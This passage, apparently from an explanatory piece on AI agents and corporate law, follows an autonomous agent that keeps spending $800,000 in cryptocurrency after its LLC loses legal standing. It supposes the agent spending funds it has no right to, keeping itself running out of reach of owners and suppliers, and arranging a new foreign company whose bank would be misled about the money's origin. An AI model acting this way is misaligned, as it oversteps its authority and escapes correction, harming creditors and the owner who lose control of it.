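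The agent's keys still work on Monday afternoon, because cryptocurrency transactions don't require a registered company. With no new income, the $800,000 in cryptocurrency would pay for 20 months of computing and services. If Circle froze the USDC, the bitcoin alone would last seven and a half months, assuming its price held steady.

The agent can spend this money but has no right to it. If Ruth controls the cloud account, she can shut the software down, but she may lose the $800,000 if she doesn't get the keys first. If she lets the agent continue, the contracts it makes in the LLC's name no longer bind a company and may bind her.

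If Ruth had resigned a year earlier and nobody had replaced her, no owner would come forward when the bank froze the $1.2 million, which is 60 percent of the firm's money. The suppliers could ask a court for their $400,000. The other $800,000 might sit in the account for years or pass to a government as unclaimed property.

The agent can still spend the cryptocurrency. It can sell bookkeeping to customers who don't look up the company, and pay suppliers who don't ask who is paying them. It might pay someone like Ana, the accountant in the earlier example, to form a new company in another country. That company's bank would ask where the money came from, and the true answer would be that it came from a company a court had declared void. A supplier who wanted to stop the spending would have no company or owner to sue. Its best option would be to persuade the cloud provider to close the account.
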